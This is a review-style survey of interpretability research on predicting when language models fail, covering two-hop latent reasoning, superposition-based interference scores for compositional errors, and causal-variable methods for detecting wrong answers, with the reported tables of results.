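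Internal measurements of a trained model are most useful when the settings are new or when models differ only in their seeds. Even then, researchers have mostly learned what to measure by comparing dozens or hundreds of small models. The developer of a very large model may have only one finished run and would have to assume that the measurements mean the same thing at that size.

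## Two-hop questions and explanations found after the failure

A two-hop question requires two facts, and the model needs the first to know which second fact to look up. For example, to give the birth year of the author of *1984*, the model must recall that George Orwell wrote the book and that Orwell was born in 1903. Researchers call the intermediate answer, here Orwell, the bridge entity. Models often fail such questions when they must answer without writing out their reasoning, even when they know both facts.

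Researchers saw this failure before they looked inside the models for its causes, so their explanations did not begin as predictions. An explanation can still imply predictions about new questions or models, and researchers have since tested some of these predictions.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues named the problem in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects, and found that the gap, the share of questions a model gets wrong despite knowing both facts, did not shrink as models got larger.

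In newer models, the gap shrinks with size, but slowly. On four tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. The gap did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

### First answers that come too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the cause in six open models. One of their questions was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which leads from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They dropped any question that a model could still answer with a part such as "Imagine" or "the performer of" removed, since the model might have been guessing. They compared questions each model got right with ones it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

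To find out when a model had identified the bridge entity, researchers copied the model's internal vector at one token and layer into a separate prompt, designed to make the model describe whatever the vector represented. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, the vector must have contained information about him. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9, at the last token of the song's name. The final answer appeared around layer 14, at the last token of the question.

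This order suggests a reason for the failures. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in the early layers may be missing from the later ones. If the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that store his spouse's name, it can't go back to those layers.

Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching. They recorded a vector at a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the vector at the same token in an earlier layer. The information then passed through the intervening layers a second time. They counted a failed question as rescued if patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer.

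| Model | Layer where the bridge entity first appears, right answers | Same, wrong answers | Failures rescued by patching the end of the first hop | Failures rescued by patching the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
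| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The rescues show that many of these models had the information they needed but did not use it. They are weaker evidence that the models failed because the bridge entity appeared too late. A model with 32 layers has up to 496 pairs of layers to try, so some rescues may be luck, and choosing the right pair requires knowing the answer. In two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes. One of those, Pythia 6.9B, also had the highest rescue rate, which is hard to explain if lateness caused most of its failures.

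The account implies that questions should fail more often when the first answer takes more layers to appear. Someone could count those layers by running only the first part of each question, such as "The performer of Imagine is", and then rank the two-hop questions by how likely they are to fail before trying any of them. Biran and colleagues did not do this. They did expect longer chains to work in the same way, which other researchers have since examined.

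### Training far past memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied the problem in small models whose training data they controlled. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained eight-layer transformers on all 40,000 facts. The training data also included two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared only on their own.

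The models fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, when they still got less than 10% of new two-hop questions right. Wang and colleagues kept training them for about 50 times as long, and accuracy rose to nearly 100% on new questions built from the 95%. This delayed improvement is called grokking. On questions built from the other 5%, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

They swapped internal vectors between prompts to trace how the trained model reached its answers. The lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers use it to look up the second fact, so the upper layers need their own copy of that fact. Training favors storing this copy only if the fact was the second step in some training question, and the 5% never were. Chang and colleagues' coverage identifies similar gaps from the training data alone.

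The same reasoning explains why the model stops memorising. In one experiment, the training data contained about 274,000 two-hop questions, so memorising everything meant storing about 314,000 items. A model that looks up facts in two stages needs at most two copies of 40,000 facts. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, so stronger weight decay should make the improvement come sooner, and Wang and colleagues found that it did.

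They also trained models to compare two entities, for example by age. These models did generalise to facts they had only seen alone. The lower layers can look up both ages at the same time, so one copy of each fact is enough. A forecaster can therefore predict that questions that need two facts side by side should be easier than questions that need one fact to find the other.

However, a sudden late improvement is not a reliable sign that a model uses the two-stage method. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that the improvement and the circuit for that method can each occur without the other.

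### Unfamiliar first and second facts

The questions that Wang and colleagues' model failed combined two facts it had only seen alone. Their explanation implies that only the second fact should matter. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two facts separately in newly trained models. They also tested a looped transformer, which passes its output through the same layers again. A looped model doesn't need a second copy of each fact, because the second step can use the layers that handled the first.

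| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Perfect | 100% | 100% |
| Only seen alone | Used in two-hop training | Improved late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Used in two-hop training | Only seen alone | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Only seen alone | Only seen alone | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

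The ordinary model failed exactly where the explanation implied it would. Looping helped, as Wang and colleagues had also predicted and had seen in a smaller test. This explanation has the best record on new combinations of any proposed for two-hop failures.

Researchers still disagree about the details. Zhang and colleagues think that training on single facts teaches the upper layers only to turn a finished answer into output, so those layers never learn to look up facts. When the team trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words, accuracy on the questions the model had failed rose substantially.

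*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) attributes more of the failure to the training data. In the usual experiments, nothing requires a model to treat an entity in an answer as the same entity when it appears in a question. Adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself let models answer the unseen combinations. The paper describes the resulting one-layer solution as a shortcut rather than step-by-step reasoning. It also suggests that ordinary pretraining partly teaches this mapping, because text often repeats names. If so, these artificial experiments may overstate how often large models fail.

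Looping also has limits. The models in most of these experiments learn to predict only the answer, while real language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models to predict every token and tested them on questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. Both a standard and a looped transformer got almost all of them wrong. A new design that feeds the bridge entity into the second pass as if it were an input word did better for a while, but then its accuracy fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

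*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure on a larger scale. Models had to answer questions such as when someone's friend has a birthday, where the friend was one of 100,000 people. In most of the experiments, they rarely succeeded for a held-out group, even when they could separately name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

### Answering without the middle step

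These explanations assume that a model works out the bridge entity at all. Khandelwal and Pavlick checked this by converting the residual stream at each layer into the words it most resembled. When Llama 3 (3B) gave the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite nearly always showed up first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never did, even when the answer was right.

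The researchers could largely predict which method the model would use. For each task, they looked for a single shift that turns the vector for the input, such as a film title, into the vector for the answer. The better this shift worked, the weaker the trace of the middle step, with a squared correlation of 0.65 across tasks. But the method a model used was only weakly related to its accuracy (0.22).

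Intuitively, a model that goes straight from film to year has learned an association that should help little with a new combination, such as film to director's birthplace. Khandelwal and Pavlick raised this possibility but did not test it. Lu and colleagues have since predicted two-hop errors from the angles between a model's representations of the single steps.

### Chains of three and four facts

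Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Layer-Order Inversion* whether the step-by-step account holds for longer chains. They ran two older open models on questions with up to four hops. Their published counts imply that Llama 3 8B has a compositionality gap of 41% on two-hop questions and 59% on both three-hop and four-hop questions.

On two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1, as expected. On four-hop questions that the model got right, however, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6, which could not happen if the model worked through the chain one step at a time.

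Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, partly from the wording of the question, and that later layers select among them. A model then fails if it recalls the right answer too weakly or doesn't select it. If so, long chains should fail most when the wording gives little hint of the answer. The researchers inspected questions the model had already failed and found weaker traces of the later answers, but they did not test this prediction on new questions.

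*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* removed many such hints by excluding questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. None of the explanations had predicted so large a difference.

### How many hops current models manage

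In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions designed to be hard to guess, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Some prompts included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
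| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Missing facts can't explain much of this, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single steps right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. (Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unnoticed, which would make the model's scores too high.)

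These results also settle a prediction Leo Gao made in January 2023, that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao chose two test questions. The first was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. The second was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler, while Opus 4.5 never did. Greenblatt concludes that the prediction was wrong.

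Other results fit the idea that the difficulty lies in looking up one stored fact after another. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right on two-hop questions but 89% when it only had to add two facts, which it can look up in parallel. When the prompt repeated the question and included tables of the relevant facts, Claude Opus 4.5 got every three-hop question right and over 75% of four-hop questions. But smaller models can struggle even with the facts in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models scored near chance on a very simple two-hop task of this kind, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, began to do better.

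The benefit of filler is harder to explain. Filler gives the model more tokens at which to compute but no more layers to pass through in sequence, so it should not help much if models failed only because they ran out of layers.

By September 2026, the limit had risen again. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning ...*, Subramani estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage roughly four or five hops without written reasoning, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One set of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question identified the city less directly than the one before.

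| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the last drop suggests that the length of the chain itself matters. But these results come from 20 to 50 attempts at a single set of related questions, and Subramani describes the whole study, which used 24 prompts, as unsystematic.

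According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra is a looped transformer. Subramani suspects that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, as the work on small models would predict. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that Astra's hidden computation is not much deeper than GPT-4's. If he is right, depth alone can't explain the jump from GPT-4, and access to stored facts becomes a more plausible cause.

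It is far from proven that looping caused Astra's improvement. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, warns that the first reports may have misunderstood the technique. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to looping. Gemini 3 Pro had also already improved greatly on GPT-4. Only OpenAI could run a proper test, which would compare two versions of Astra that differ only in whether they loop.

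## Forecasts from the geometry of concept representations

The layer-order account of two-hop errors concerns when a model finds each fact. Lu and colleagues looked instead at how similar the model's internal vectors for the two steps are, and used this to forecast which combinations it would get wrong. They call the search for such combinations Adversarial Concept Search. (ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the same study as *Lossy Superposition*.)

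### Storing more features than dimensions

A feature is a property of a text, such as being about cats or being in Spanish. Many researchers think a model stores each feature as a direction in the residual stream, so that the vector at a token is the sum of the directions for the features present. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks store more than d features by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

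The directions for two concepts can overlap without losing information. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, where 0 would mean a right angle and 1 the same direction. A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 has the vector (2.6, 0.8). Subtracting 0.75 times the second number from the first gives the strength of "cat", exactly 2. Multiplying the second number by 1.25 gives the strength of "happy", exactly 1. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the same pair of features to make the point that the probe that reads "cat" has to be at right angles to the direction for "happy", but the two features' own directions can overlap.

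When there are more features than dimensions, exact recovery also requires sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present in any one text. If at most k of m features are present, a suitable non-linear procedure can recover all their strengths exactly, using a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes, which only multiply and add as in the example, need a number of dimensions that grows roughly with k² and still leave a small error. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give an example with a million features, of which 100 are present at a time. Ignoring constant factors, the non-linear procedure needs about 920 dimensions and linear probes need about 20,000, compared with the 4,096 in a typical residual stream.

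### Why overlap hurts once there is noise

Exact recovery assumes that the vector contains nothing except the features. In a real model, other activity may shift it slightly. The probe for "cat" above is (1, −0.75), which has length 1.25, so a shift of 0.1 can change the reading by up to 0.125. In general, for two directions with cosine c, the probe multiplies the noise by up to

1 / √(1 − c²)

This factor is 1.005 for a cosine of 0.1, 1.25 for 0.6 and 3.2 for 0.95.

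Lu and colleagues argue that superposition in language models is lossy for reasons like this. A model's later layers may also read features with imperfect probes. If every probe is off by at most η, they prove that the error in any feature's strength is at most

ε + ηk‖A‖

where ε is the error with ideal probes, k is the number of features present, and ‖A‖ is a number that grows as the directions of those features get closer together. For two features, ‖A‖ is √(1 + |c|), so it rises only from 1 to 1.41 as the directions go from a right angle to identical. This theorem therefore supports the idea that overlap does harm, but gives little reason to expect a large effect.

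### Measuring compositional interference

To forecast failures, Lu and colleagues calculate the compositional interference of a combination:

CI = max over i of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summing over every j other than i

The model represents the n concepts in a combination as vectors a₁ to aₙ. The interference score is the largest value obtained by summing each concept's overlaps with the others and dividing by n. With two concepts, the score is half the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A pair with a cosine of 0.1 (an angle of 84°) scores 0.05 and a pair with a cosine of 0.6 (53°) scores 0.30, so the forecast is that the model is more likely to fail on the second pair. The score ranks combinations but doesn't give a probability of failure.

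To forecast whether a model can give the birth year of the author of *1984*, the researchers run it on two separate prompts, one for the author of *1984* and one for the birth year of George Orwell, and take the vector at the last token of each. The forecaster has to know the intermediate answer, George Orwell, but doesn't have to run the model on the combined question.

Raw vectors are a poor guide because prompts of the same type share a large common component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (11, 0) have a cosine of 0.995. If they come from a group of prompts whose average vector is (10, 0), subtracting that average leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are at right angles. Lu and colleagues centre every vector by subtracting the average of its own group. They identified the groups for Llama-3.2-3B by looking at plots, and used a clustering algorithm for the other language models.

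A language is too varied for a single direction, so they represented it as a subspace, a set of directions at right angles to each other. For Spanish, they collected the model's vectors from 1,200 passages of Spanish text and kept the directions that together accounted for 99% of the variance. They took the vector for each fact from an English prompt, such as "the capital of Spain is". The language's directions don't overlap with each other, so the interference is the sum of the fact's overlaps with them, divided by n. With three language directions, n is 4, so overlaps of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 give an interference of 0.9/4, or 0.225.

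### Results on SCAN

Lu and colleagues trained 24 small transformers on SCAN, the dataset of simple commands. The residual stream had between 8 and 64 dimensions, and the training data included between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. They set aside one model that got only 17% of new commands right and ten that got at least 99% right, because a ranking is hard to evaluate when nearly all the results are the same. The published PR-AUC scores cover 11 of the remaining 13 models. All 11 beat the model's failure rate, which is what guessing would score. Six of them are:

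| Dimensions | Share of commands in training | Failure rate | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| 64 | 4% | 0.209 | 0.319 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.532 | 0.572 |
| 64 | 8% | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| 64 | 16% | 0.015 | 0.076 |
| 8 | 32% | 0.051 | 0.089 |

The forecast was weaker for commands with only two concepts. Many of those failures were errors in interpreting a single word, such as jumping three times for "jump twice". Interference between concepts doesn't obviously explain these errors.

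In 11 of the 13 models, interference correlated more strongly with correctness than did either the frequency of the individual words in the training data or how often they occurred together. In the model with the strongest result, the correlation was −0.28 for interference and −0.14 for co-occurrence.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the forecast contained anything specific to a model. They trained models on identical data with different seeds and kept 75. For each model, they compared the ranking from its own vectors with the 74 rankings from the others. On average, a model's own ranking came 42nd, where 1st is the worst and chance would give 38th. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of what the rankings captured was probably common to all models trained on the same data.

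### Two-hop questions

The two-hop test used 26 datasets, most of them from Khandelwal and Pavlick, and included only questions for which the model could supply both facts. The table gives results for three models. A negative correlation means accuracy fell as interference rose.

| Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC | Correlation across groups of questions | Correlation across single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
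| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.855 | −0.210 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.902 | −0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.914 | −0.207 |

(An appendix gives the size of Llama's group correlation as 0.885.)

The researchers sorted the questions by interference, divided them into groups and averaged the accuracy in each one. The correlations across groups are much stronger because averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions. Suppose a model gets 8% right in the riskiest tenth of the questions, 11% in the next, and so on up to 35% in the safest. The correlation would be perfect across the ten groups but only 0.21 in size across single questions, about the same as for Llama. The model would still fail 65% of the questions forecast to be safest.

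For comparison with other forecasts, Llama's correlation across single questions would correspond to a ROC AUC of about 0.64 if the interference scores of right and wrong answers were both normally distributed with the same spread. A forecast this accurate is useful for choosing what to test first, but too weak for deciding which answers to trust.

Without centring, Llama's correlation across single questions changed from −0.21 to +0.18, and PR-AUC fell to 0.778, slightly below the failure rate. Groups of prompts differed in both typical interference and difficulty, which hid the relationship within each group. A forecaster who chose the wrong groups could therefore get the ranking backwards.

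Lu and colleagues compared these forecasts only with the failure rate. Someone who knew which of the 26 datasets were hardest might have predicted failures as well or better. The relationship between interference and failure also held among questions whose parts came from the same pair of groups, which partly answers this objection. Lu and colleagues checked whether word frequency predicted failures in SCAN, but they did not run a similar check on the rarity of facts in the language models. OLMo's training data are public, so that check should be possible for at least one of the three models.

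### Facts in other languages

A model may answer a factual question correctly in English but fail in another language. Earlier studies suggest that models often convert such questions into a form shared between languages, retrieve the fact and then produce the answer in the language of the question. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the task as combining a fact with a language. The table gives the PR-AUC of their rankings within each language, with the failure rate in brackets.

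| Language | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.65 (0.59) | 0.66 (0.59) | 0.23 (0.24) |
| Dutch | 0.42 (0.22) | 0.38 (0.32) | 0.24 (0.22) |
| French | 0.49 (0.35) | 0.53 (0.41) | 0.25 (0.17) |
| Hungarian | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.53 (0.42) | 0.71 (0.63) |
| Japanese | 0.70 (0.61) | 0.41 (0.40) | 0.37 (0.31) |
| Korean | 0.77 (0.71) | 0.64 (0.53) | 0.55 (0.42) |
| Russian | 0.50 (0.33) | 0.87 (0.72) | 0.58 (0.40) |
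| Spanish | 0.51 (0.33) | 0.61 (0.47) | 0.35 (0.24) |
| Ukrainian | 0.67 (0.60) | 0.75 (0.58) | 0.57 (0.42) |
| Vietnamese | 0.72 (0.63) | 0.90 (0.83) | 0.71 (0.57) |

The forecast beat the failure rate in 29 of the 30 cases, although for Japanese on Llama-2-7B the difference could easily be due to chance. The exception was Chinese on Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which had a lot of Chinese in its training data, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese, in which case the English vector would be irrelevant. The explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result. One way to test it would be to check whether fact vectors taken from Chinese prompts predict Qwen's failures in other languages.

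Forecasts for whole topics were less reliable. A developer deciding what to translate would want to know, for example, whether a model will do worse on national capitals or on dates of death. On held-out facts from 20 topics, the correlation between a topic's interference and Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was significantly negative in five of the ten languages. It was slightly positive in Vietnamese and only −0.07 in Russian, the language in the researchers' example of a developer with a limited translation budget. For two-hop questions, the correlation across datasets was −0.61 for Llama but not significant for OLMo or Qwen.

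### What the forecaster still has to test

A developer using this method would have to write and score a sample of combined questions before forecasting results on the rest. Interference predicts failures better in some layers than in others, so Lu and colleagues chose the layer using a validation set of 10% of the combined questions, which the model had already answered. They usually chose a middle layer, such as layer 13 of 27 for Llama's two-hop questions. For facts, they also used validation results to decide how many directions should represent a language. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works with a layer fixed in advance for a new model or task.

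The study tested no reasoning models. A model that writes "George Orwell" before looking up the birth year can take the two steps one at a time, so interference between them may matter less. Lu and colleagues suggest that interference might instead accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, but they have not tested this.

The largest language model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and wider models might have fewer failures of this kind. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that in simple models with strong superposition, the prediction error caused by overlap is roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

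### Homomorphism error

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) measures how well the vector for a combination can be calculated from the vectors for its parts. An and Du fit a small formula to predict the vector for "jump twice" from those for "jump" and "twice". The homomorphism error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual vectors. A low error suggests that the model combines "twice" with different actions in a consistent way.

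Researchers trained small transformers on commands similar to SCAN's, inserting 0 to 15 meaningless words such as "foo" into the training inputs. As they added more of these words, the homomorphism error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012 and average accuracy on longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the averages had an R² of 0.73.

This figure can't be compared with Lu and colleagues' results. It describes how accuracy varied, over a range of about five percentage points, as the researchers changed one feature of the training data. It also concerns a model's overall accuracy, so it can't be used to identify which commands will fail. The method also requires the model's vectors for some combined inputs, although these can come from the training data rather than the test data.

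An and Du also trained models to keep the homomorphism error low. Accuracy on longer commands improved significantly (p = 0.023), which is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation alone. But in this training, the formula receives the vectors for both words and must predict their average. A formula that simply averaged its inputs would have zero error regardless of what the model had learned, so it is unclear how much the measure reveals about composition.

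### Whether overlap must cause errors

Barin-Pacela and colleagues dispute that overlapping directions prevent a model from handling new combinations. They created artificial data in which some concepts never occurred together in training. A procedure given the true direction of every concept could still estimate the strength of one concept in new combinations with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 concepts. The researchers conclude that failures on new combinations are "not inherent to superposition".

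The result depends on knowing the true directions. When the procedure had to learn them from data, accuracy was as high as 92% with 500 concepts or fewer, but much lower with thousands. A linear probe scored 83% on the smaller problems. It could do well in training by relying on a second concept that always accompanied the one it was meant to detect, but it failed when the second concept was absent. These experiments tested outside tools for reading a model's vectors, so they don't show how well the model's own later layers read them.

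Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes can read features even if the features' directions are almost identical. In their construction, each direction is the sum of a large part shared by every feature and a small distinctive part. Centring would remove the shared part and leave directions nearly at right angles, so this case is compatible with Lu and colleagues' method. Garg and colleagues also prove that the directions of different features must be almost at right angles if all the directions and probes have lengths close to 1 and recovery is nearly exact.

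*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts and tested on all of them. It concludes that if the classifiers are always right, and give the same probabilities whichever adequate set of combinations they learned from, the directions for different concepts must be at right angles. In several families of vision models, the average overlap between such directions was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. Models did better on new combinations when an image's vector was closer to a simple sum of vectors for its concepts, but the paper does not report that they did better when the directions were closer to right angles.

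Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the vectors are read. Overlap between directions does little harm when the readout is built with every direction known and its input has no noise. Uselis and colleagues assume that the readout must be learned from a limited set of combinations, which is closer to a language model's situation.

Some overlap may even help. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia. Words that often occur together ended up with overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental overlap from overlap that reflects how concepts are related. The formula for compositional interference treats all overlap as harmful.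 Lu and colleagues mention helpful overlap as a possible reason why the two-hop questions with the highest interference were not quite the hardest for OLMo and Qwen. However, Prieto and colleagues note that the benefit depends on words occurring together as they did in training. On an unusual combination, such as Christmas in July, the same overlap could cause errors.

Models may also correct some of the interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, shifted the residual stream of six language models in an early layer and measured the effect near the last one. Small shifts had little effect. Larger shifts had more effect when they followed the direction of a single concept, such as gender or wealth, than when they followed a mixture of two. Random directions showed no such difference, which suggests that the models partly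 filter out activity that doesn't match a feature. Based on the published fit, though, a shift along an even mixture needs to be only about 5% larger to have the same effect. The paper does not test whether stronger filtering makes a model better at combining concepts, so the effect of filtering on forecasts from angles is unknown.

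## Forecasts from causal mechanisms inside the model

The interference score uses a model's internal vectors without establishing that the model relies on them for its answers. Other researchers first look for quantities that the model does rely on. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses such quantities to judge whether a model's answers to altered versions of a task are right.

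### Swapping internal values between two questions

One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. A simple rule is to check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, then answer yes if both are true. A model that follows this rule should represent the result of each check somewhere inside it. Such a result is called a causal variable if changing it changes the answer as the rule implies.

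Researchers test this with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the model's internal vector for one question (the source) into its vector for another (the base). The table gives an invented example.

| | Base question | Source question | Base question after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 5 and 10 | 2 and 4 | 5 and 10 |
| Price | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Above the lower limit? | No | Yes | Yes (copied) |
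| Below the upper limit? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer | No | No | Yes |

The answer to both questions is no, but for different reasons. Copying only the result of the lower-limit check should change the base answer to yes. Copying the source's final answer couldn't do this, so a successful swap is evidence that the model stores the check separately.

To find where a variable is, researchers train a search procedure called distributed alignment search on thousands of pairs of questions. It adjusts a set of directions in the residual stream until swaps along them produce the answers that the rule implies. The swap is

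h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

where h_base and h_source are the vectors for the two questions and the columns of R are the directions. Multiplying by RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. In the simplest case, where the vectors have three numbers and only the first holds the variable, a base of (4, 1, 7) and a source of (−2, 5, 3) give (−2, 1, 7). The share of swaps that produce the expected answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

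Huang and colleagues located the lower-limit check in layers 8 to 10 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the upper-limit check in layers 11 and 12, both at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Counterfactual simulation tests whether a variable taken from a new question has the expected effect in other questions. For the price task, it works roughly as follows:

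1. Collect ordinary questions that the model has answered correctly, so that the result of each check is known.
2. Run the model on the new question and save its answer and its internal value for one of the checks.
3. Insert that value into the known questions, one at a time, and record the new answers.
4. Use the rule to work out what those answers should be, and calculate the share that match.

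Suppose the model answers yes when asked whether a price of 12 lies between 8 and 15. Under the rule, a yes means the price passed both checks. The tester inserts this question's value for the lower-limit check into 20 known questions where the price was too low but otherwise acceptable. All 20 answers should change to yes. If 19 do, the score is 0.95 and the original answer is probably right. If only 11 do, the score is 0.55, which suggests that the model never clearly established that the price was high enough.

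Value probing is cheaper because it needs no swaps once the variable has been located. The tester trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value, such as whether the price is above the lower limit, from ordinary questions the model answered correctly. On a new question, the score is the probability of the most likely value:

score = max over values v of P(v)

A probability of 0.98 suggests a reliable answer, and a probability of 0.55 suggests a risky one. An ordinary correctness probe learns from examples of right and wrong answers. Neither of the new methods needs wrong answers for training, which helps when a model rarely makes mistakes on ordinary questions.

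Both methods detect unclear values better than clear but mistaken ones. If a model confidently treats a price of 3 as higher than 5, the classifier will also be confident. Counterfactual simulation has the same problem if the tester infers the variable's value from the model's own answer.

Both methods detect errors rather than forecast them, because they use the model's internal activity on the question being judged, although the paper describes its aim as predicting behaviour. A developer could use them to choose which answers to check. They have one advantage over Lu and colleagues' interference score, which requires the model's answers to some of the combined questions. Huang and colleagues located the variables and chose all the settings using only ordinary questions.

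*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) proposes a related measure based on how easily small changes to a model's internal activity alter the meaning of its answer. Computing this measure would also require running the model on the question first.

### Results on altered tasks

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: the price question, saying which of two people received an object, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. They altered each task in two ways that left the solution the same, such as adding typos or translating names. The model's accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points.

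They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its own output) and with a correctness probe at the last token of the prompt. Half of the test answers were right. The table gives the ROC AUC in seven of the ten altered settings. For confidence, it uses the best of four versions in each setting.

| Altered setting | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
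|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recipients with Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City questions in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| City questions after examples from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice with a distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Reworded Harry Potter instruction | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

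Counterfactual simulation had the best score in eight of the ten settings and improved the average ROC AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

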